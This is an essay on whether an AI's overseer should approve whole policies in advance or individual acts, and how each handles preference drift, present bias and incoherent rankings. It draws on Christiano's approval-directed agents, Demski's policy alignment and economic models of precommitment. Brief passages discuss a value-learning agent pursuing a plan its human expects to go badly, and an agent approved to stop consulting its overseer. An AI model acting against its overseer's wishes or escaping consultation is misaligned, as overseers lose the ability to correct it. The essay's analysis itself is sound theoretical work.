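# Approving an AI's policies in advance or its acts one at a time when the overseer's preferences change or conflict

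## What it means to approve an act or a policy

An overseer is a person whose approval determines what an artificial agent does. She can judge each act when the agent is about to take it, or she can judge policies, which are whole plans of conduct, before the agent starts and leave it to carry out the one she likes best. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed both. The word "overseer" comes from Paul Christiano's proposal, in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, that an agent should take whichever action it expects her to rate highest. In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski proposes that the agent do what the human would want of it from a fixed starting point.

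The choice between the two methods seldom matters if the overseer's preferences are stable and consistent, but few people have such preferences. If she approves acts one at a time, her latest preferences govern the agent, whereas a policy approved in advance holds it to the preferences she had at the time, possibly long after she has dropped them. A third option is to divide authority between her earlier and later selves.

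### Histories, policies and ratings

A history is everything the agent has done and observed up to some moment. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every history the agent might meet, including histories in which the overseer says that her values have changed. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) formally defines a policy for a simple task as a map from all past actions and rewards to the next decision, and the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward. A policy is more than a list of acts because it can make each act depend on what has happened so far. For example, "Water the beans unless it rained last night" is part of a policy, and an agent that follows it uses the weather report as fully as any other agent would.

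Write Vₜ for the overseer's ratings at time t, by the preferences she holds at t. The two methods are then:

- Act approval: at each time t, after history h, the agent takes the act a with the highest Vₜ(a | h).
- Policy approval: at time 0, the overseer picks the policy π with the highest V₀(π), and the agent follows π from then on.

An overseer who rates acts one at a time needs to forecast her own later approvals, because the value of an act usually depends on what the agent will do afterwards. A naive approver wrongly expects those approvals to match her present preferences, while a sophisticated approver predicts them correctly. Even if the two have identical preferences, they can steer the agent to very different results.

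Sometimes the rules agree exactly. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* describes a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which gives a reward with unknown probability s and the other with probability 1 − s. An agent that updates its beliefs after every reward and then takes the option that looks better does as well in expectation as any policy could. Both options reveal the same amount about s, so the agent never has a reason to accept a worse option now to learn more. The agreement also depends on the measure of success staying the same throughout the task, and a real overseer's measure may change.

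Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, models an agent and its overseer. The agent chooses an action, which may affect the world. The overseer, who knows everything the agent knows, sees the action and perhaps something of the world. She then gives a score equal to the expected value, given her evidence, of a utility function, which is a numerical measure of how much she wants each state of the world. The agent chooses the action that maximises this score. Oesterheld proves that the overseer's method of calculating expected value determines the agent's behaviour if she scores the action alone, while the agent's own method determines it if she scores by looking at the results. The model covers only one decision, but that decision may be the choice of a policy, so the model fits both kinds of approval. Because it uses a single utility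 function, it cannot represent an overseer who changes her mind about what she wants.

### Drift, framing and incoherence

Suppose an agent looks after the overseer's garden. In March she wants vegetables. By June she wants flowers, though she has learned nothing new about the soil, the price of food or her own diet. This is preference drift, a change over time in what she values that does not come just from learning facts. If a test in June had found lead in the soil, her change of mind would have been ordinary learning, and a policy approved in March could have covered it by telling the agent to grow vegetables unless the soil turned out to contain lead.

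When the overseer's preferences drift, the two methods can lead to different actions. Under act approval the agent digs up the beans in June, but under policy approval it leaves them in place unless the March policy contained a deferral provision, a clause that requires the agent to follow her later judgment. Without such a clause, the result is lock-in, in which the agent keeps acting on her earlier preferences after she no longer holds them.

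A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes only from how the same options are described or grouped. Suppose an agent asks each morning to spend £2 on plant food, and the overseer agrees each time. She would have refused if the agent had asked in advance for approval of the same purchases as a policy costing £730 a year. Act approval presents choices one at a time and policy approval presents them together, so a framing effect can make the two methods disagree even if no time passes and the overseer's values stay the same.

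Judgments can also be incoherent, meaning that no single consistent ranking of the options could produce them. Suppose the overseer prefers roses to lavender, lavender to dahlias, and dahlias to roses. If lavender is in the bed, she will approve replacing it with roses, then the roses with dahlias, then the dahlias with lavender. After three replantings the bed is back to lavender, and she has paid for all three. Policy approval would stop the replanting, but it would not settle what to plant. For every policy there is another she prefers, so she has no highest-rated policy until she finds a way to break the cycle.

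Gaps in a ranking can do similar damage even without a cycle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, Chrisoula Andreou discusses incommensurable options, which a person cannot rank against each other. An overseer who cannot rank a garden against a pond might give up a well-kept garden for a pond, and later give up the pond for a shabbier garden. She could defend each trade, but she ends up with a worse garden than the one she started with.

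### Updateless agents

The best policy chosen in advance can differ from the best acts chosen one at a time even when the overseer's preferences neither change nor conflict. Oesterheld mentions this briefly and sets it aside, citing among other cases the absent-minded driver, who must decide whether to turn at an intersection without remembering whether he has already passed one like it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example with simpler arithmetic. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly has written a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Once the virus is released, the agent can stop it by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if sure that the agent will pay. After the release, paying is the better act, because the agent loses $100 million instead of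 at least $150 million. But refusing is the better policy to choose before the release, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus, so the agent would lose nothing.

An agent that refuses here is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that was best from a fixed earlier standpoint and does not work out its best course afresh after each observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) defines this property as calculating expected utility without conditioning on what the agent has observed. An agent that compared whole policies but took it as given that the virus was already loose would still pay, so comparing policies is not enough to make an agent updateless. By the same reasoning, an overseer who endorsed a new policy every morning would be practising act approval, even though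 each set of instructions was longer. Policy approval keeps to the beliefs and values held at time 0.

### A chore within four days

Present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever is happening now, is a more familiar case than blackmail by a perfect predictor. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) illustrates it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. O'Donoghue and Rabin suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February, but that most people would put the work off if asked on 1 April. Decision theorists call it dynamic inconsistency when a person prefers a plan beforehand but prefers to depart from it when the time comes, without having learned anything relevant in between.

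In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, a person counts today's gains and losses in full and multiplies all later ones by a factor β, which is less than 1 for anyone with a present bias. (The model also allows for ordinary discounting of the future, but they leave it out of their examples for simplicity.) In their main example, someone must write a report on one of four Saturdays and miss that day's film, and the films get better each week. To adapt this to an overseer and an agent, suppose the agent has to take the overseer's computer apart once within the next four days to replace a failing part. The repair is worth the same to her whenever it happens, but she loses the use of the machine for the day, and the loss is 3 on day 1, 5 on day 2, 8 on day 3 and 13 on day 4. Her β is one half. If the agent has not done the repair before day 4, it must do it then.

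The table gives the cost of a repair on each day as it appears to her at the time of judging.

| She judges on | Repair on day 1 | Repair on day 2 | Repair on day 3 | Repair on day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Day 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Day 2 | – | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Day 3 | – | – | 8 | 6.5 |
| Day 4 | – | – | – | 13 |

Policy approval uses the top row. On day 0 every cost lies in the future, so she halves them all and their order stays the same. The smallest result is 1.5, half the cost of repairing the computer on day 1, so she approves a policy of repairing it then. When day 1 arrives, she would rather wait, because she now counts the repair at its full cost of 3 and waiting at 2.5, but the agent no longer needs her permission.

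A naive approver decides one day at a time, using the costs in the table. On day 1 she compares 3 now with 2.5 tomorrow and tells the agent to wait, expecting to approve the repair on day 2. On day 2 she compares 5 now with 4 on day 3 and waits again. On day 3 she compares 8 with 6.5 and waits once more. On day 4 she has to approve the repair, which costs her 13. Day 4 did not become her preferred option until day 3, and on the first two days she did not expect to wait that long.

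A sophisticated approver reasons backward from the last day. She knows that on day 3 she would wait, because she would weigh a repair on day 4 at 6.5 and an immediate one at 8. On day 2, then, the alternative to an immediate repair is a repair on day 4, and she will approve the immediate one because 5 is less than 6.5. On day 1 she expects that approval, so she compares 3 now with 2.5 tomorrow and waits. The agent does the repair on day 2, at a cost of 5.

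Policy approval does best here only because she gives it early enough. If the agent had asked her for a whole policy on the morning of day 1, she would have used the second row and chosen day 2, which the sophisticated approver also ends up with without approving a policy.

A more accurate forecast of one's own approvals does not always bring a better result. In *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, Sarver (2024) applies the same four-day example to a person who knows she will be biased but underestimates how much. Her true β is 0.5. If she expects it to be 0.55 from tomorrow on, she does the job on day 2. If she expects 0.65, she does it on day 4. But if she expects 0.62, she does it on day 1, because she wrongly believes that if she waited, she would not do it until day 3.

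Even a small bias can do harm. Under Sarver's general condition, a naive person puts off a chore with a fixed reward if tomorrow's cost is less than today's divided by β. With β at 0.95 and a cost that grows by 5 percent a day, a naive approver would wait every day, and by the fiftieth day the chore would cost her nearly eleven times what it did on the first. A sophisticated approver with the same bias would never accept a delay that raised the cost by more than about 5.3 percent. If the costs in the four-day example had more than doubled each day, say 3, 7, 15 and 31, both kinds of approver would have acted on day 1 and agreed with the policy of day 0. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives more general conditions, for consumption plans, under which naive and sophisticated choices coincide and nobody revises the original plan, even though tastes change.

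Foresight can also make things worse. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's reversed version of the example, a person has a coupon for only one of the same four films, and 3, 5, 8 and 13 are immediate pleasures. Judged on day 0, the best film is the last. A naive person waits until the third week, then takes 8 over 13 at half weight. A sophisticated person foresees that choice, so in the second week she would take 5 over 8 at half weight. She foresees this too, so in the first week she takes 3 over 5 at half weight. An agent that booked her outings by act approval would therefore send her to the worst film because she correctly predicts her later choices.

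An actual overseer may be a naive or a sophisticated approver, and O'Donoghue and Rabin see signs of both in how people behave. People join Christmas savings clubs and book themselves into alcohol clinics, which only makes sense if they expect their later selves to misbehave, but they also keep predicting willpower for tomorrow that they did not have today. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most dynamically inconsistent subjects were either naive or resolute, meaning they did not let the inconsistency affect their behaviour, and very few were sophisticated. One problem for policy approval is that a naive approver believes she will approve the right acts when the time comes, so she sees no need to endorse anything in advance, although she is the person whom advance approval would help most in the case of the repair.

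The four-day example makes policy approval look better than it is because of how O'Donoghue and Rabin measure welfare. They admit that comparing welfare is "in principle problematic" for someone whose preferences at different times disagree, so they judge from a "long-run perspective", a fictitious period 0 in which the person has nothing to decide and weights all later periods equally. This choice of perspective hardly matters for the naive approver, who on any of the days would rather have had the repair on day 1 than on day 4. But it does matter when comparing day 1 with day 2. The overseer prefers day 1 on day 0 and day 2 on day 1, so calling day 2 a mistake means favoring her day 0 preference.

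When an overseer puts off a repair because of a temporary bias toward the present, it is easy to side with her earlier plan. A week later that bias will have passed, and she will probably agree that she should have got the repair over with at the start. The gardener who wanted beans in March and flowers in June will not go back to wanting beans once June is over, and she may think that her March self had poor taste. The calculation used for the chore does not settle which of her two preferences the agent should follow.

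## The case for approving whole policies in advance

A supporter of policy approval would have the agent leave the beans in the ground. Economists and philosophers have given several reasons for sticking to a plan, but they developed most of them for people who procrastinate or give in to temptation. Some of these reasons fail for a gardener who has changed her mind for good. Demski's argument deals most directly with artificial agents, and it began with a disagreement about beliefs.

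### Demski's proposal

*Policy Alignment* gives examples in which an agent learns a person's utility function, tries to maximise it, and is still not perfectly aligned with that person. The agent goes wrong because it acts on its own beliefs about what will happen, which the person does not share. Demski wrote the piece after telling Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher studying how an AI could work out what people value, that such cases were possible. Armstrong had asked for examples.

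Demski first called the alternative "policy approval", but thought the name sounded too much like Christiano's approval-directed agents and asked readers for a better one. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, suggested "policy alignment".

The proposal assumes a robot that is helping a perfectly rational human. She has a probability function Pₕ, which gives her degree of belief in each possible state of the world s, and a utility function Uₕ, which measures how much she wants it. The robot is in an epistemic state e, meaning everything it knows at that point, and it can take any of the actions a₁ to aₙ. What she would like it to do in state e is:

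R(e) = the action aᵢ with the highest value of Σₛ Pₕ(s | R(e) = aᵢ) × Uₕ(s)

In words, she takes each action in turn and supposes that the robot would respond to state e with that action. She works out how likely each state of the world would then be, multiplies each likelihood by how much she wants that state, and adds up the results. She does not suppose that the robot is actually in state e. She can therefore do the calculation for every possible e before anyone switches the robot on, and her answers together make up a policy. (Strictly speaking, the formula picks the action for each state separately, while some versions of updateless decision theory compare complete policies. Demski mostly ignores the difference.)

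A value-learning agent, which learns the human's utility function and then pursues it, would use the same formula with its own probabilities in place of hers. Demski describes a plan that the agent expects to turn out well and the human expects to turn out badly, with no time to test who is right. The value learner goes ahead because it judges the plan good for human values, while the policy-aligned agent holds back because the human would not want it to proceed. Demski admits that a sensible value learner might have set up safeguards long before then, since people like to be involved in big decisions about their future.

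One reader objected that an AI that knew the winning lottery numbers ought to buy the ticket, even if the human didn't know that it knew them. Demski answered that this depends on whether the human considers the AI's beliefs about lotteries reliable. If she does, she will like the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is confident of the numbers, and the AI will buy one. Otherwise, she has no reason to want it to. The AI can also search for plans that she would never have thought of, or rely on any forecasting method that she trusts more than her own judgment. It uses its own beliefs only to estimate her beliefs and wishes, so it will go against her wishes only if those estimates are wrong.

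Demski compares this to updateless decision theory. An updateless agent avoids conflict with its future self by keeping to its initial standpoint, and a policy-aligned agent avoids conflict with the human by keeping to hers. The strongest argument for the proposal is that she has no grounds for complaint if, in every situation, the agent does what she would want it to do there.

But the formula does not specify a time for Pₕ and Uₕ. It removes all conflict between a human and an agent if the human has a single standpoint, whereas the gardener has one in March and another in June. An agent that keeps to her March standpoint agrees with her perfectly in March and openly conflicts with her in June. The comparison with updateless decision theory suggests choosing March, because an updateless agent always keeps to its earliest standpoint, but Demski's argument for adopting the human's standpoint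 does not show which of her standpoints to adopt.

### Overseers without a coherent outlook

Demski sets irrationality aside at the start but later admits that real people probably don't have coherent beliefs, and not only because they haven't worked out the logical consequences of what they know. The agent would therefore have to decide which of the overseer's beliefs to take seriously and which to treat as mistakes. Value learners face the same problem with desires, and avoiding it was part of the appeal of policy alignment. An agent that had to make the overseer's beliefs coherent before consulting them would be following a standpoint it had partly invented.

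Armstrong commented that the post undersold the idea by assuming coherence. Armstrong wrote that one advantage of asking for approval is that people can express preferences about their own preferences even when these are inconsistent, such as "I want to do X, but don't force me to do it". Demski agreed that the proposal might handle people without a utility function better than value learning does, but had wanted to treat the simpler case first.

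In Armstrong's example, an overseer wants to exercise but hates being nagged. She could approve a policy under which the agent suggests a run each morning and drops the subject if she says no. She would not have to decide how much she values fitness compared with being left alone, as she would if the agent needed a utility function from her. Armstrong was talking about approval in general, though, and an overseer who approved acts one at a time could get the same result by allowing the suggestion and forbidding anything further. Approving a policy has the added advantage of letting her settle both parts together before the morning, when she may be reluctant to get out of bed.

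### Precommitment

The best-known argument for binding a later self comes from Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*. The paper opens with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus tells his crew to tie him down and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz then imagines a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time and knows exactly what the future holds. At date τ, the value of a consumption plan C is:

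Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) × u[C(t), t] dt

Here u is the satisfaction gained at date t from consuming C(t), and λ is a weight that depends on how far t is from the present. As time passes, u stays the same, but the weight on a given date changes as that date gets closer. Strotz proved that a person is sure to keep to her original plan only if λ has the form kᵗ, so that each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. She then compares 1957 with 1958 in the same way in 1956 as she does in 1957. With any other weights, including the extra weight on today that delayed the computer repair, she may plan in 1956 to save during 1957 and change her mind when 1957 comes.

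Someone who knows this about herself can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, as a sophisticated approver does, or she can precommit by removing her later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz thinks people would always rather precommit if they were certain about the future. He chose to receive his own academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, even though he could have used the interest he gave up. He suggests that joining the army is perhaps the strongest precommitment device open to most people, except possibly marriage.

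Strotz argues that if a person can predict how her weighting of near and distant satisfactions will shift, she is rational to bind herself today. This supports approving policies in advance for chores, savings and anything else that present bias might spoil. It does not extend to the gardener, because Strotz keeps the utility function u fixed, and her change from beans to flowers is a change in u. Strotz also lists uncertainty about future tastes among the reasons people do not precommit more often, and adds that they will even pay to keep their options open.

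Strotz was also unsure whether a person's earlier or later wishes should prevail. If someone sets up an irrevocable trust and later tries to revoke it, "at which date should sovereignty inhere in the maker?" Strotz thought such questions might have no answer, because a person over time is like a series of different people, but offered a practical rule. A person can judge as well as anyone how much one of his future selves should matter compared with another, so he should be free to bind himself as long as the binding starts a couple of years after he decides. For an overseer, this would mean approving a policy well before it takes effect, when no act under it is close enough to tempt her. However, Strotz limited the rule to cases without risk or uncertainty, which excludes an overseer whose preferences may change.

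Later economists dealt with changes of taste directly, including Hammond (1976) in *Changing tastes and coherent dynamic choice*. One argument in this work concerns Dutch books, sets of deals that each look good to a person when she accepts them but together guarantee her a loss. Selden and Wei note that people whose tastes change are less exposed to Dutch books if they do not revise their plans. The argument covers lasting changes of taste as well as passing ones. If the gardener pays £20 in March to swap flower seedlings for beans, and £20 in June to swap them back, she has spent £40 to end up where she started.

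This gives the agent a reason to keep to one plan, but not to favour her preferences in March over her later ones. A plan to grow flowers all year would also have saved the £40. She may not even regard the money as wasted, since she had beans while she wanted beans and flowers once she wanted flowers. Much of the economics of "changing preferences" concerns a different kind of case. According to Shefrin (2025), economists who speak of changing utility functions typically mean procrastination and other kinds of dynamic inconsistency.

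### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational person could keep to a plan without anything forcing her to. She chooses the plan she likes best at the outset and then carries it out, even if by then she would otherwise choose something else. McClennen called this resolute choice.

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, explains the argument with the example of a woman on a coffee break. When the break starts, she would most like to watch one episode of a TV show. Her second choice is to watch nothing, and her last is to watch two episodes and leave her work unfinished. After the first episode she would most like to watch another, though she still prefers one to none. After the second she returns to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped at one. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and watches nothing, even though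 she prefers one episode to none at every point. A resolute chooser watches one episode, as planned, and goes back to work.

McClennen assumes that one way of choosing is better than another if it leads to a result that the person prefers, or likes at least as well, at every moment in the story. He concludes that being resolute is rational whenever resolution does better than sophistication by this test.

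The test doesn't require her old preferences to come back, so the argument can cover a permanent change of values. Suppose the gardener knows in March that she will want flowers by June and will dig up any beans she has planted. In March she prefers a bed of gravel to beans that she later destroys, so if she is sophisticated she lays gravel. But suppose that in both March and June she would rather have beans all summer than gravel. Then a policy of growing beans and leaving them alone would suit her better than gravel at both times, even though in June she would like flowers best.

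McClennen's argument would not work if, in March, she preferred three months of beans to gravel. She would then plant the beans even though she expected to dig them up in June. Her June self would get the flowers she wants without any resolution, and a policy of keeping the beans would make that self worse off. So the argument supports holding the later self to the plan only when the earlier self would otherwise have done something both dislike.

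Thoma does not think it succeeds even then, at least if being rational means serving the preferences one has when acting. Once the viewer has seen the first episode, her present preferences favour watching another, and they also favour a method of making decisions that lets her. Calling the resolution a bargain between her earlier and later selves does not help. If they are like separate people, the later self never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that a neighbour has harvested the rest of his field, hoping for help in exchange. It might be nice of the farmer to help, but he never promised to. If the two selves are one person, she has changed her mind about what she wants, and there is no one else to whom she owes it to keep the resolution.

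Thoma allows that the viewer's deeper desires may have stayed the same all along, and that her wish for a second episode did not reflect them. Stopping after one is then rational because it is what she really wants, and she does not need McClennen's argument. Thoma finds a version of the argument useful in one situation, when a person's deeper desires do not settle which of two rankings she should have. Sticking to either ranking would then keep her from drifting between them and ending up with a result that is worse by both, like watching nothing. Some gardeners could be in this situation. If beans and flowers both suit what a gardener cares about, she loses little by keeping to her March choice.

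An overseer whose agent carries out her plans avoids one difficulty philosophers have raised about resolutions. Natalie Gold, in *Guard against temptation*, asks how someone can be motivated to follow a plan that goes against her current judgment. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) adds the worry that an intention to stand by one's intentions will be too weak, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. The agent is not tempted and works more like the app that Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines installing on a phone to cut off social media after five minutes. Pettigrew points out that the app costs something, so its user ends up with slightly less than a person with perfect willpower would. An overseer who already has an agent can get the same service for almost nothing. But this only makes it easier to hold her to the plan. It doesn't settle whether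 anyone should.

Pettigrew's more serious objection to resolute choice is that it seems to make it irrational ever to form new preferences and act on them. Once someone could choose a plan for her whole life, she would pick the one that best satisfied her preferences that day and be bound to it from then on. This is a remote worry for most people, because nobody has such a plan, but a policy that assigns an act to every history the agent might meet is one, at least for everything the agent controls. Pettigrew also observes that people are less inclined to side with the earlier preference when the change is lasting, as when a person who valued her friends and her volunteering above family life adopts a child and comes to value parenthood more.

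### Plans that resist reconsideration

The philosophers of action Michael Bratman and Richard Holton make a more modest claim for plans. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention. A partial plan settles some questions about the future, so a person can work out the means, rule out options that do not fit, and coordinate with other people. It can do this only if it is fairly stable. A gardener who has decided to build a greenhouse over the summer has to order glass, hire a builder and clear the ground, and she will never finish if she reconsiders the decision every morning. Bratman concludes that rational planners are under some pressure to keep their plans stable, but he thinks the general usefulness of planning does not fully explain why a person should stick to a plan in a particular case.

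Holton observes that temptation often changes people's beliefs as well as their desires, so someone who gives in may sincerely think at that moment that giving in is best. Because she would judge badly if she reopened the question then, Holton concludes that it can be rational for her not to reopen it. A resolute person does not act against her considered judgment, because she never forms a new one. For Holton, weakness of will is being too ready to abandon one's resolutions. Holton and Bratman disagree about when it is rational to reconsider, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*.

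Both arguments support policy approval. An overseer who approves acts one at a time has to judge each one afresh, often when she is tired, hurried or tempted, and an agent working on a long project needs to know that she will still want it next month. But both arguments concern how easily she should reopen a question, and neither implies that she should never reopen it. If the gardener thinks calmly about her garden for several weeks and still wants flowers, she is not abandoning her resolution too readily. Bratman's reasons for stability still apply, because digging up the beans disrupts whatever she has built around them, but she can weigh that disruption against the benefits of changing the plan.

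### New evidence and new values

A common complaint about fixed policies is that an agent bound to one cannot learn. Demski replies that updateless agents act most of the time as if they had updated on what they observe, and the reason is a matter of arithmetic. When the overseer rates a policy at time 0, she adds up a term for each history h that the agent might meet:

V₀(π) = Σₕ P₀(h) × (the value to her, by her preferences at time 0, of what follows h if the agent does π(h))

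If the agent's act after h affects only what comes after h, then each term can be made as large as possible without touching the others. The best policy therefore has the agent do after each history what she would tell it to do now if she knew that this history was the true one. (The rule fails for the blackmailing researcher's virus, because there the agent's response to the virus affects whether the researcher releases it.)

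Suppose that in March the gardener rates vegetables at 10 if the soil is clean and at −20 if it contains lead, rates flowers at 4 in either case, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance of lead. Without a test, growing vegetables has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as growing flowers. If the test is free, a policy of testing the soil, then growing vegetables if it is clean and flowers if it contains lead, has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. She approves that policy once, and if the test finds lead, the agent switches to flowers without asking her again.

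The same policy covers the history in which the soil is clean and she announces in June that she now prefers flowers. The agent believes her, but the announcement doesn't change her March ratings for clean soil, which are 10 for vegetables and 4 for flowers. Learning in March that she would prefer flowers in June would have given her no reason, by her March values, to plant them. The test result changes her view of which act best serves what she wants, while the announcement shows only that what she wants has changed. The philosopher L. A. Paul draws the same distinction. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) explains that what Paul calls a personally transformative experience changes a person's utility function but need not teach her anything new.

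The June announcement would matter if her March values already gave it a role. If she wanted vegetables in March only because she expected to enjoy them, the news that she will enjoy flowers more is evidence about how to get what she wanted all along, and the best March policy tells the agent to switch. Pettigrew describes a view that every apparent change of preference works this way. A woman who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all her life, while changes in her body altered what gives it to her. If the view were right, a well-made policy could deal with every change in advance, and the dispute with act approval would mostly disappear. Pettigrew doubts that the view covers the adoption case, where it is hard to name anything that the parent wanted equally before and after and that explains both preferences.

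Demski also makes a point that makes learning harder to distinguish from value change. A person's choices depend on the product of her probabilities and utilities, so nobody can recover the two separately from her choices, even those she would make in imaginary situations. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker discovered this, and Demski calls the operation that trades one for the other Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. For example, a gardener who does not cover her plants at night may think that frost has a 1 percent chance and care about frosty nights as much as any others. Or she may think it has a 10 percent chance and care roughly a tenth as much about what happens on frosty nights. Both descriptions predict the same choices, including what she will do if she hears a forecast of frost.

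Both descriptions predict the same response to the forecast, so the ambiguity does not interfere with learning from observation. It causes a problem when her choices change without any observation to explain them. If she starts covering her plants in June with no news about the weather, her choices fit both a change of belief (she now thinks frost is more likely) and preference drift (she now cares more about what frost does). However, if she used to rank beans above flowers and now ranks flowers above beans, with every fact about the garden held fixed, no change in her probabilities can explain the reversal.

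Demski thinks the blur between beliefs and desires favours approving policies, because the agent needs only the combination of the two that the overseer's choices reveal and never has to separate them. One reader of the post disagreed, suggesting that the two differ in practice because probabilities respond to new information and idealised utilities do not, though the reader granted that humans do not have idealised utilities. The overseer herself might want the agent to respect any better beliefs she comes to hold but ignore any new tastes. Someone would then have to tell the two apart, and her choices may not provide enough information to do so.

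### Demski and Dai on locking in a present outlook

Dai's main objection to *Policy Alignment* was that a person's present beliefs may not deserve such authority. Dai said he was very confused about what probabilities to hold and would change them in many ways given the right answers to a set of philosophical problems. He doubted that they contained anything an AI should learn and use uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, Dai would want the AI to use its greater intelligence to find the correct ones. If they only measure how much a person cares about each possible world, Dai thought that perhaps the AI should use that person's own.

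Demski answered that the best policy for someone who knows they are confused does not lock in the confusion, because they already expect good arguments to change their mind. An agent that follows their present outlook will therefore act very differently in situations where such arguments turn up, and may spend a lot of computing power looking for them.

The answer works for arguments that she would now accept as reasons to change her mind, because her present outlook includes how to respond to them. It does not help the gardener, because nothing in the gardener's March outlook would count coming to love flowers as an improvement. Demski did not think the answer settled the matter even for beliefs. Demski accepted policy alignment only to the extent of accepting updateless decision theory, which was "not entirely", and thought it unclear whether a person should regard her present probabilities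 as having "any useful content which should be locked in forever".

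## The case for approving acts one at a time

Demski's doubt about locking in a present outlook counts in favour of act approval, which gives the agent nothing to lock in. Christiano made the best-known proposal for act approval in 2014. Some philosophers of rationality have argued separately that a person's past plans have no authority over what she does now.

### Christiano's approval-directed agent

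In Christiano's proposal on Arbital, an agent, Arthur, estimates before each action how a human, Hugh, would rate every available action "if he considered it at length", then takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything himself, so he can oversee many agents with little effort. Arthur can also predict the ratings Hugh would give if he had far more time, assistants and computing power than he really has. The predictions can cover even very small decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore.

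Hugh's ratings have to show how strongly he prefers one action to another, as well as which he thinks best. In Christiano's example, Arthur comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has one of 0.01, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead gives 1 to crossing a sound bridge, 0 to crossing one that collapses, and 0.995 to waiting in either case, waiting has an expected rating of 0.995 and driving still has one of 0.99, so Arthur waits.

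In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano groups this proposal with others that serve a user's "short-term instrumental preferences". A chess player may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game and live a fulfilling life, and an act-based agent works from preferences near the start of that list. Christiano thinks this makes it tolerant of errors. Even an agent that understands its user poorly will guess that she wants it to ask her what to do, and her answers will improve its understanding. But the agent has only as much foresight as the user, so it will not do a job in March if she cannot see why that job matters for September.

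Christiano expects that agents that start with slightly wrong ideas about the user will "converge to the same place" in the long run. This assumes that the user's preferences don't change. A gardening agent that plants beans first may turn the user into a keen cook, while one that plants flowers first may turn her into a painter. She could approve every step in either case, and the two agents could still produce different gardens.

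### Deciding only when the situation arises

Christiano's main argument about changing one's mind is that design choices can become locked in. An AI with the wrong goal may never correct it, and the same applies to less obvious choices, such as its initial probabilities or its attitude to infinite quantities. Approval-direction requires "only extremely minimal commitments". When something unforeseen happens, the agent does what its overseer, Hugh, most approves of at that point, so he doesn't have to decide beforehand what it should do. If he approves, the agent can also look for flaws in its own design or even change its overseer.

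In March the gardener has no opinion about what the agent should do if a rare orchid comes up among the beans. A policy must assign an act to that history anyway, and to many others. An agent that makes one of ten possible observations each day could face any of 10³⁰ histories over 30 days. The gardener may understand a policy as a general rule without having thought about most of the acts it requires. Under act approval she considers only the histories that happen, and she can look at the orchid before she decides.

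Demski's reply to the complaint that fixed policies cannot learn also applies here, since a good policy does after each history what the overseer, when she approves it, would want done in that case. But her view about the orchid in March is a guess about a situation she has only imagined. By June she may be better informed, even if her values haven't changed.

Christiano assumes that the overseer's values will stay the same. He writes that an approval-directed agent wants its overseer to become wiser and know more, so "the overseer is not stable, but the overseer's values are". This is true of a gardener who finds lead in her soil, but not of one who stops caring about vegetables. Nothing in the agent's rule keeps her values steady, because the agent only consults her. If Hugh's values stay the same while he grows wiser, his March self should be glad to leave decisions to his June self, who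 will serve those values with more knowledge. If his values change, act approval follows the new ones, and his March self may regard that as a loss.

Act approval does not rule out lock-in either. Christiano notes that the overseer determines whether the agent stays approval-directed, by approving or disapproving of actions that would change how the agent makes decisions. One such action would be to stop consulting the overseer after May. A gardener who was sure in March that beans were best might give that action the highest rating, and the agent would take it. That single approval would bind her later self as firmly as approving a whole policy.

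### Approved steps and approved results

One objection to approving acts one at a time is that the approved acts may not produce overall behaviour that the overseer wants. Christiano addresses this with the example of Arthur, an AI, predicting the ratings of Hugh, its overseer. Arthur might run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, and then choose each step of the calculation in the same way. "If Hugh is coherent", Christiano says, steps that Hugh rates highly lead to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of, just as steps that maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it.

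If Hugh has one fixed set of beliefs and values, this follows from dynamic programming, a method of solving a long problem backward from its end. Let V(h) be the value to him of the best course still available after history h. Then:

- V(a | h) = the expected value of V(h′), where h′ is h followed by act a and whatever the agent observes next
- V(h) = the highest V(a | h) among the available acts

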